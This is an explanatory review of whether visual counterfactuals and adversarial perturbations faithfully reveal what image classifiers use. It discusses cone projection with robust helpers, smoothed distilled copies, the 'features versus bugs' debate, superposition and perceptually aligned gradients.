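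Alternatively, the target's own gradient may strengthen recognisable traits once the helper has introduced a few. The ablation result would fit either explanation, because features should appear as the cone widens in both cases. It would be more informative to use different classes for the two gradients. If the target's gradient were computed for a weevil and the helper's for a beetle, the finished picture would show which had more influence.

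### Whose knowledge the picture shows

Luu and colleagues object that people use counterfactuals to judge what the target classifier has learned, and a supporting model can obscure this. A viewer who sees a well-formed weevil may conclude that the Swin transformer recognises weevils by the long snout, when the snout came from the robust network. Luu and colleagues designed ECED, which edits a region chosen by a heat map, partly to avoid a robust classifier. Farid and colleagues likewise concluded that the changes made with cone projection cannot be attributed to the target alone.

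A test with a random classifier supports the objection. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied the method to a classifier whose gradients toward the target class were meaningless. Cone projection still supplied meaningful directions, which came from the robust classifier, and the paper calls this undesirable. An honest method should produce nothing recognisable for such a classifier, because it has learned nothing. A trained target may have more influence than the random one did, but the test means that a recognisable change isn't evidence of what the target has learned.

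The flip rate also doesn't show whether the visible change is what flipped the label. When Luu and colleagues ran cone projection on a Swin transformer, it flipped 83% of labels between zebras and sorrels, and all of them for the other two pairs of ImageNet classes. The target therefore responds to something in nearly all these pictures but, as with ACE's edits, that may be a faint pattern instead.

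A fairly simple check would be to make the counterfactual with the robust classifier alone and then give it to the Swin transformer. No gradient from the Swin transformer would have shaped the image, so if its prediction flipped, the flip would have to come from features that both networks respond to. This would show that the Swin transformer responds to the visible change, but not that it relies on it.

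Augustin and colleagues, however, offer some evidence that the counterfactuals don't depend on the quirks of one particular helper. They paired each of three robust helpers with each of three standard classifiers (a Swin transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet) for two starting images. For a given standard classifier, changing the helper altered the counterfactuals only a little, about as much as changing the random seed.

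The helpers could still have a large influence. All three had gone through similar adversarial training, and *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing* reports that the gradients of robust models point in similar directions even when their designs differ. Swapping one helper for another may therefore barely change the helper's contribution. Keeping the helper fixed and changing the target is more informative. The team did this for several classes and found, for instance, that counterfactuals toward "church" and "stupa" (a Buddhist monument) mainly changed the roofs and towers for all three standard classifiers. They took this as a sign of which features are important to the classifiers, but the shared helper could also explain it.

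### The watermark on the apples

A stronger piece of evidence involves a mistake that the robust helper makes. When Boreiko and colleagues generated counterfactuals toward "granny smith", a green apple, text-like marks kept appearing in the pictures. They inspected the 1,300 training photographs for this class and found watermarks on 90 of them, 53 from the same stock-photo company. They then pasted an imitation of that company's watermark onto test photographs and measured precision, the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" that really show one:

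| Classifier | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Standard EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3% | 68.3% |

This is a good use of a robust classifier. Its counterfactual led to a hypothesis, and a test on real photographs confirmed that two standard classifiers also respond to the watermark. But the effect is smaller than it looks in the table. The percentages are consistent with a test set that has 30 photographs of these apples. If the set has 30 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the standard ResNet-50 wrongly labelled about 22 of roughly 30,000 other pictures "granny smith" with the watermark, up from 3 without it, so the watermark alone seldom decides the label.

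Augustin and colleagues later made counterfactuals toward the same class for three networks. The text appeared for the robust classifier but not for the Swin transformer or the ConvNeXt, even though that robust classifier was the helper for both. The classifier being explained can therefore visibly change the counterfactual, and cone projection doesn't simply copy everything the helper would produce on its own.

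Those two classifiers may not actually ignore the watermark. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on a larger version of ImageNet may have weakened the association, but they say that this needs more analysis. Boreiko and colleagues didn't include either classifier in the watermark test. They did include an EfficientNet that had also learned from a much larger collection, and it still responded to the watermark. If the Swin transformer and the ConvNeXt do too, the counterfactuals missed a feature that affects them.

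The geometry also makes the missing text harder to interpret. Let $a$ be the pull toward text in the target's gradient and $b$ the pull in the helper's. When the gradients are at right angles, the step contains a pull of $0.87a+0.5b$. If the target's output doesn't depend on text, $a$ is zero and half of the helper's pull remains, so cone projection can add features that don't affect the target's output. To cancel the helper's pull completely, $a$ would have to be about $-0.58b$, which means the target's gradient would have to point away from text quite strongly. Alternatively, the pictures may have become apple-like in some other way first, which weakened the helper's pull toward text.

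Other mistakes appeared for both kinds of classifier. Many training photographs of tench show someone holding the fish, and counterfactuals toward "tench" contained human hands and faces for the robust classifier and both standard ones. Counterfactuals toward "bee" showed flowers rather than bees, and those toward "tiger cat" showed the face of a tiger, because the training photographs for that class include tigers. All these networks learned from ImageNet, so they may well share the associations. But the helper has them too, and it alone could have produced the hands and flowers. Running the Swin transformer on photographs of flowers without bees would show whether it labels them "bee".

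The paper's user study doesn't test how well cone projection explains a standard classifier, because its target was a robust classifier, which needed no projection. Twenty researchers judged 44 counterfactuals from each method. They found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of those made with the diffusion model, compared with 48.4% of those made with the direct attack of Boreiko and colleagues. The main quantitative comparison used the same robust target, so it has the same limitation. Both results suggest that a diffusion model makes a robust classifier's counterfactuals easier to interpret.

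### A smoothed copy of the target

Augustin and colleagues list the dependence on a robust model as a limitation and suggest looking for another way to remove noise from the gradient. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues developed one in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) also uses a second classifier, but this one is a smoothed copy of the target, trained on the target's outputs. The robust classifier in cone projection is trained without using the target.

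Bender and colleagues argue that a diffusion model solves only part of the problem. It keeps the search among realistic pictures, but a classifier's score can also rise and fall erratically from one realistic picture to the next. An edit that exploits such a local variation says little about how the classifier behaves more broadly. Their ideal remedy is to replace the gradient at each point by a weighted average over the surrounding pictures:

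$$g(x)=\int \nabla f(x-z)\,k(z)\,dz,$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score and $k$ gives the weight for each displacement $z$.

Averaging a function over nearby inputs removes local variation but keeps the broad trend. For example, $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ is a straight line with a small ripple. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope vary between −4 and 6, so a search that follows the slope often goes the wrong way. Averaging over a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 removes practically all of the ripple and leaves a slope of 1.

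Averaging over all the pictures near a photograph would take far too much computation. SCE therefore uses distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, adapted the method to large pretrained image generators and wrote out the training objective for the copy $\hat f$:

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x)\big)+\lambda_1 L_{\text{MixUp}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{LS}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{Adv}}\Big].$$

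The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the probabilities that the copy and the original assign. The others make the copy smoother:

- MixUp blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportions. A mixture of 70% of a smiling face and 30% of an unsmiling one should get a score of 0.7 for "smiling", so the output changes steadily between them.
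- Label smoothing (LS) replaces complete certainty with slightly less. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the copy should assign 95% to the correct class instead of 100%. This discourages extreme scores and steep gradients.
- Adversarial training requires the copy to keep the correct label when an attack slightly changes the picture.

The copy has the same architecture as the original, except that it uses activation functions chosen to make the gradient vary more gradually.

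SCE edits a photograph much as ACE does, by following a gradient back through a diffusion model's denoising steps, but it takes the gradient from the copy instead of the original classifier. The original is used only to label the edited picture after each round, and the search stops once that label has changed. In an ablation on simple artificial images, removing the smoothing reduced the flip rate from 100% to 2%.

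### What smoothing can lose

Bender and colleagues define a faithful counterfactual partly by whether it follows the classifier's main variations rather than local ones. To flip "smiling" to "serious", they prefer a decisive change to the mouth over a faint combination of changes to unrelated pixels. This preference is reasonable if the faint combination never occurs in photographs. But a variation that covers only a tiny region of picture space can still affect many real images if they lie in that region.

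A watermark that always looks the same could have such an effect. If the score in the one-variable example also had a narrow peak of height 5, with a standard deviation of 0.02, at a value that many real photographs share, the averaging that removed the ripple would reduce this peak to a height of about 1. The smoothing depends only on the peak's width, not on how many photographs lie under it. A counterfactual made with the smoothed score could therefore miss something that regularly determines the original's label.

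Adversarial training can remove real dependencies in a different way. In the earlier linear classifier with one shape input and 10,000 texture inputs, the gradient is the same everywhere. Averaging would therefore leave it unchanged, and the smallest change would still be mostly texture. Adversarial training would push the copy away from texture, because an attacker could shift the score by 5 by moving every texture input by one standard deviation, 0.01. This would be an improvement if the texture inputs vary independently. If they rise and fall together, the training would push the copy away from a feature that accounts for half of the variation in the original's score.

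The training labels also matter, because only the first term of Zeid and Bender's objective uses the original's outputs, while the other three use the dataset's labels. Where the original makes a systematic mistake, the first term rewards copying it and the others reward correcting it. With large values of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, the copy would become much like an independently trained robust classifier, and the objection to cone projection would apply to it too. The copy is less likely to lose a misleading cue that is common in the dataset, because the labels reward learning it. They don't reward keeping a mistake left over from the original's earlier training on other pictures.

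Zeid and Bender also tested whether smoothing requires a second classifier. For a classifier of blond hair, they compared the copy's gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages the original's gradient over several noisy versions of the picture. They measured the share of successful flips that also changed the label given by a smoothed network. This was 44.4% with the original's raw gradient, 80.0% with SmoothGrad and 86.7% with the copy. On this measure, most of the benefit came from averaging the original's own gradient. The measure also favours the copy, because it counts a flip as genuine only if a smoothed network's label changes too. A counterfactual that exposed a real quirk of the original would count as a failure if smoothing had removed that quirk.

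## Do perturbations carry features the classifier uses on real images?

Diffusion filters and smoothed copies both remove noise-like patterns from a classifier's gradient. How much this matters depends on whether the classifier uses those patterns to label photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial perturbations carry features that standard classifiers use on real images. In their view, photo datasets contain patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people. Networks learn to use these patterns through ordinary training, and attacks work by changing them. They concluded that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people, and that methods which favour natural-looking explanations hide what the network uses. The criticism that these methods hide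 features would also apply to a diffusion filter.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A measure of how furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a measure of some faint texture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

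$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0 .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0 .$$

For a useful, non-robust feature, the first average is clearly positive and the second is negative. The feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but small changes to the picture can make it indicate the wrong class.

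*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) analyzes features that are weighted sums of pixel values, $a^\top x$. An attacker who can move a picture by a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ can lower such a feature's average correlation with the label by $\varepsilon\lVert a\rVert/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ across the data. A feature is therefore fragile when real pictures vary little along it. Goh found that none of the main directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs vary was both useful and fragile, since the fine-grained directions were the most fragile but also the least useful. But adding up many weak directions, each with the sign that fits the label, gave a feature that was both.

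Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as a useful, non-robust feature, and an attacker can reverse it by changing only the useless part. A perturbation that did this would contain nothing that predicts the class, so an experiment is needed to find out what real perturbations contain.

### Training on relabelled pictures

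Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train a standard classifier on photographs.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class and use PGD to make a small change that gives the picture this label.
3. Relabel the changed picture with the target class. A dog perturbed toward "cat" still looks like a dog, but its label is now "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
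5. Test the new network on untouched, correctly labelled photographs.

To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong. If the perturbations only exploited accidents of the first network, they should teach the second one nothing about real cats. The team ran the experiment with targets drawn at random for each picture, and again with one fixed target for each class, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. The new networks labelled these shares of the test photographs correctly:

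| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

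Fixed targets are the stricter test, even though the accuracy is lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019, *Discussion and Author Responses*) explained why with a feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs and that an attack can move by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the new label. Each attack moves it 0.1 toward that label, which leaves an average correlation of 0.1. A new network could learn this correlation and use it to tell real cats from dogs, even though the feature is robust. With fixed targets, the labels are swapped, so the correlation starts at $-1$ and the attack raises it only to $-0.9$. A network that learned this feature would call real cats dogs. To classify real photographs correctly, the network has to use features that the attack can reverse.

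Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features contribute. After training with random targets, a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features reached 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the result for the ImageNet subset.) After training with fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features are misleading. The 43.7% therefore probably comes mostly from non-robust features. The fixed targets also rule out Goh's mixed features as the main explanation, because an attack would reverse only their useless part and the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label.

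### Perturbations that flip labels and teach nothing

Distill, an online journal, published Goh's comments with several others and the team's answers. The most damaging to a simple reading of the experiment was Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design as the attacked network $f$, from different random starting weights, and minimised

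$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The first term pushes the attacked network toward the target, and the second keeps the other ten at the correct label. The attack therefore has to avoid patterns that the networks share and exploit flaws peculiar to $f$. Nakkiran then relabelled the pictures with fixed targets, moving each class to the next one on the list, and trained a new network on them. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

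| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations that flip the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Perturbations that also send another network to the target | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Real photographs that the new network labels correctly | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Real photographs that it gives the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both attacks flip nearly every label, but the new network learns almost nothing about the target classes from Nakkiran's perturbations. Instead, it recognises what is visible in the picture and gives it the shifted label. A 99% flip rate therefore doesn't show whether the perturbations carry predictive features.

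The results for ordinary PGD also complicate the original finding. The new network followed the visible content of real photographs 40.4% of the time and what it had learned from the perturbations 23.7% of the time. When the perturbations were limited by Euclidean distance instead, it followed the visible content less often (27.3%) than what it had learned from the perturbations (33.2%). Engstrom and colleagues replied that their own networks had also relied more on the non-robust features. Which of the two a network relies on more apparently depends on how the perturbations are made.

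Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile features in any ordinary sense. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could tolerate large changes to every pixel. But after a deep network trained on 10,000 images until it memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data. An adversarial perturbation computed from the fully trained network would mostly show a side effect of memorising wrong labels, though the network presumably still labels ordinary images by whether they are black or white.

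Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that standard attacks, at least part of the time, reverse patterns that help a network classify new photographs. They accepted that an attack can instead exploit a pattern that the network weights heavily but that doesn't help. They also pointed to a link with transfer, where an attack made for one network fools another. Among five network designs, attacks on the original network most often fooled those that learned the most from the relabelled pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks trained on them don't learn to classify real photographs.

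Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that a new network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a CIFAR-10 network to a test accuracy of 63.1%, had it label the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified pictures with their wrong labels had a test accuracy of 49.7%. In another version, a classifier of handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels classified digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, so the original experiment is a form of distillation.

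The team partly accepted this description. A network that associates green with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and another network trained on such mistakes will learn the same association. The team considers this transfer of features to be what they had hypothesized. Distillation alone also doesn't explain why networks learned so little from Nakkiran's pictures, even though the labels matched the attacked network's outputs just as well.

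Wallace's result with clothing images, however, raises a problem for using a perturbation as an explanation. The labels on thousands of images together contained enough information to teach a network to read digits, but a single dress labelled "8" doesn't show what the classifier looks for in an 8. Similarly, 50,000 perturbations might together teach a network to recognise cats even if each one is a poor explanation of a single decision.

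### Features or shortcuts?

Ilyas and colleagues also transferred features without flipping a label. They took two unrelated photographs and changed the second until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the first. They then gave the changed picture the first photograph's label. When they used a standard network, the changed picture still looked like the second photograph, yet new networks trained on such pictures classified real photographs well. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and got 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

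Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether these patterns are any use outside ordinary training with labels. They trained networks on such pictures in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three did not use labels to learn features: matching altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise as a diffusion model does. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy on real photographs by the accuracy that the same kind of training gives on the original data. These are some of the scores on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs:

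| Kind of training | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under all four kinds of training, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. Attacks transferred well between network designs trained the same way, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, like the meaningless patterns an attacker can plant in a dataset to control a network's labels.

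The scores may be low partly because the patterns are faint. Each picture in the non-robust set looks like an unrelated photograph, and a network trained without labels is likely to learn the visible content rather than a faint pattern. Faintness is a weaker explanation for the poor transfer of attacks.

Even if Li and colleagues are right, a perturbation can still be an honest explanation. Like one of Buckner's artefacts, a shortcut may reveal little about zebras, but a developer still needs to know if the classifier uses it.

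### Separating features from bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary attacks use predictive features. They call a perturbation an adversarial bug if it exploits a blind spot of one particular set of weights without adding or removing such features. To identify bugs, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four outputs. They then computed

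$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x')\big)}{\text{average JS between real pictures of the two classes}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the averaged output, $x$ the original picture, $x'$ the perturbed one, and JS the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value of 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' output as much as replacing a dog with a cat would. A value near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the perturbation is a bug.

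For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful perturbations that count as bugs depended strongly on the size of the allowed change and on the cutoff:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than using a predictive feature, but attacks tend to use predictive features once the perturbation budget is large enough. This is awkward for counterfactual explanations, which aim for the closest image with a different label, because the smallest changes are the most likely to exploit a bug. A larger change is more likely to include a predictive feature, but the resulting image isn't the closest one.

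The measure depends on what several networks have in common, but an honest explanation has to show what the particular classifier being explained uses. If one network relied on a pattern that the other four ignored, a perturbation with that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also say that features and bugs probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure may fail where networks vary a lot from one training run to the next.

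Another of their tests uses the attacked network itself. They had trained it on pictures that were randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and varied in colour, which encourages a network to use features that survive these changes. They then made the same changes to perturbed test pictures. Pictures with ordinary PGD perturbations, limited to 16/255, kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Pictures perturbed by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to their original label. A pattern that stops working after a slight crop is unlikely to decide many of this network's labels for real photographs. Developers could run this check on a single perturbation without training another network.

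Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. It reduced the share of perturbations below 0.01 at the smallest budget from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average distance needed to change predictive features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method seems to remove many of the bugs but leave the non-robust features in place.

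### Superposition

A third account locates the problem in how networks store features. A layer with $n$ neurons can represent a feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across the neurons. Only $n$ directions can all be at right angles, but a layer can store many more features if it lets their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with every direction scaled to length 1, the layer's activity is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

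$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. Only a few features are usually active in a photograph, so interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore it, but an attacker can create far more of it.

Suppose the direction for stripes overlaps with those of 400 unrelated features, by $+0.05$ for half of them and $-0.05$ for the rest. If 20 of the 400 are fully active in an ordinary photograph, their effects mostly cancel, and their total interference with the stripes feature is typically about 0.2. An attacker can raise every feature with positive overlap by 0.05 and lower every feature with negative overlap by the same amount. The interference is then $400\times0.05\times0.05=1$, and the network responds as if stripes were fully present.

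The perturbation in this example contains no stripes, only faint traces of 400 other things. The network may well use stripes to recognise real zebras, but nobody could learn this from the perturbation. If attacks work this way, a raw perturbation correctly shows what the network is sensitive to, but not the feature it uses to make decisions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. Such networks store more features in superposition when the features occur less often, so Gorton and Lewis varied how often they occurred. The networks generally became easier to attack as superposition increased. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the networks they compared closely, features interfered about twice as much without it.

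The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, since nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than that of standard ones, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign that the robust networks have less superposition. In the last stage, PGD attacks raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351. This would happen if the attack slightly activated many features, but a dictionary learned from other pictures might also need more entries because attacked pictures are unusual. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot say how much it contributes.

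They also suggest, without testing this, that a new network can learn from the perturbations in the relabelling experiment because the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. If they are right, this learning doesn't prove that the perturbations contain the same patterns as real photographs of the target class.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived what an attack should look like. In their artificial task, each input belongs to one class, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. A linear network compresses the inputs with a matrix $W_e$ and then reads off each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The best perturbation from class $s$ to class $t$ is proportional to

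$$W_e^\top (w_t-w_s).$$

This formula changes the inputs of every class whose direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$, including classes unrelated to the attack. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension for each class, and so didn't need superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks also transferred between networks with similarly arranged features. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs varied independently and 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

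They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the final one. When an attack changed a prediction from "truck" to "car", it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The high correlation is not very surprising, because if all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, changing one score has to move the others in a fixed pattern. The narrowest network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the one with ten dimensions.

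A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so ordinary training choices can cause this kind of interference. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is always the cause. Because the features in these experiments are the classes themselves, the results don't show whether interference between stripes and hundreds of other visual features explains attacks on a real zebra classifier.

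If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, and computed the share $p_i$ of a layer's total activity that goes to each dictionary entry. The effective number of features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

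and dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. If 100 entries have equal shares, for instance, $F$ is 100, and if one entry dominates, it is close to 1. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised the number of features to as much as twice its previous level. With ten classes it lowered the number by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while some deep layers ended up with four times as many.

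This does not necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis. Bereska and colleagues found reductions on hard tasks, and distinguishing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, as Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to do, is hard for a small network. A robust network might also store more features but arrange them so that attackers cannot easily exploit them. Stevinson and colleagues likewise argue that the arrangement matters more than the amount of compression. Bereska and colleagues warn that their measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder and suits comparisons better than absolute counts. For now, the amount of superposition in a classifier is a poor guide to whether its perturbations show real features or interference.

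### From predictive to used

Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature in terms of images and labels, without reference to any classifier. Nakkiran objected that this makes the definition almost empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that differs from it only on inputs outside the real data. Two networks that used these features would give every real photograph the same label, but an attack would easily fool only the network that used the non-robust feature.

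The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary perturbations affect the first classifier and contain patterns that predict the class of real photographs. It does not show how much the first classifier depends on those patterns. For example, the linear classifier relied almost entirely on shape, although its smallest perturbation was mostly texture. If each of its 10,000 texture inputs averaged $+0.0001$ in one class and $-0.0001$ in the other, these averages would be only a hundredth of an input's standard deviation from zero, so no single input would be informative. But the sum of all the inputs would average $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, which is enough to label 84% of real pictures correctly.

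The perturbation shifts this sum by 96, so a new classifier trained on perturbed pictures with random labels could easily learn to use the sum, and would then label about 84% of real pictures correctly. That would be a strong result by the standard of the relabelling experiment, but removing the texture from real pictures would change fewer than 1% of the first classifier's labels.

Adding an invisible pattern to one photograph can make a hidden layer respond as it does to a photograph of a real cat. But this also does not show that an invisible pattern produced the response to the original cat photograph.

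Evidence that a classifier uses a feature on real images has to come from changing real photographs or the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 pictures, which greatly reduced an ordinary network's accuracy. The lower accuracy of robust networks also suggests such use. Crawford and colleagues' standard network labelled 94.1% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and their adversarially trained network 87.8%, perhaps because the standard network could use fragile patterns that the other had to avoid. But the two networks also differ in other respects, and neither result identifies a particular pattern.

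A fair test of a perturbation toward "zebra" would measure how much of its pattern each photograph of a real zebra contains, remove only that amount, and check whether the photograph loses the label. Subtracting the whole perturbation would be another attack, because it would lower the zebra score whether or not the photograph contained the pattern. In the linear example, subtracting the whole perturbation lowers the score by 5, while replacing the texture with its average usually changes the score by less than 0.1.

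## Are the readable gradients of robust classifiers more truthful?

Following a robust classifier's gradient toward "zebra" adds recognisable stripes to an image. Researchers therefore often prefer such perceptually aligned gradients to a standard classifier's noisy ones. But a readable gradient could still misrepresent the robust classifier that produced it. Even if it is accurate, it may reveal little about a standard classifier trained on the same photographs.

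### Comparing robust and standard classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues (2018) and Santurkar and colleagues (2019) established this contrast. Santurkar's team also measured the quality of pictures that its robust ImageNet classifier made from random starting images. On the inception score, which rewards pictures that a separate network labels confidently, the classifier scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But its FID was much worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. The team attributed this mismatch to the pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. Even a recognisable picture from a robust classifier may therefore contain invisible patterns that raise a network's confidence.

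*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) defines a visual counterfactual as the image within a fixed distance of the original that the classifier assigns the highest confidence for the target class. With a standard classifier, the attack used to find this image reached very high confidence almost immediately but added only fine-grained noise. With robust classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, it added pointed ears to make cats, antlers to make deer and wheels to make cars. These features began to appear at a Euclidean distance of only 1.0.

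Classifiers from ordinary adversarial training, however, could become very confident about unrelated images that showed no strong features of the class. Augustin and colleagues reduced this by also training the classifier on unrelated images to keep its confidence on them low, even under attack. On images from outside CIFAR-10, average confidence in the top class was 55.8% after adversarial training and 33.9% with their method. A robust classifier's confidence can therefore rise for reasons that a viewer cannot see.

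Adversarial training isn't the only way to get readable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

This averaging comes with a guarantee. If the two most probable classes have smoothed probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change shorter than

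$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can alter the label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.05$, the guaranteed distance is about 0.73.

Kaur and colleagues ran PGD with a Euclidean distance of 40 on standard, adversarially trained and smoothed ImageNet networks. It produced noise on the standard network and features of the target class on the others. Heavy smoothing tended to produce a single coherent object, while light smoothing scattered features across the image. However, the smoothed networks were built from networks trained on noisy or adversarial images, so the experiment doesn't show whether smoothing an ordinary classifier would work as well.

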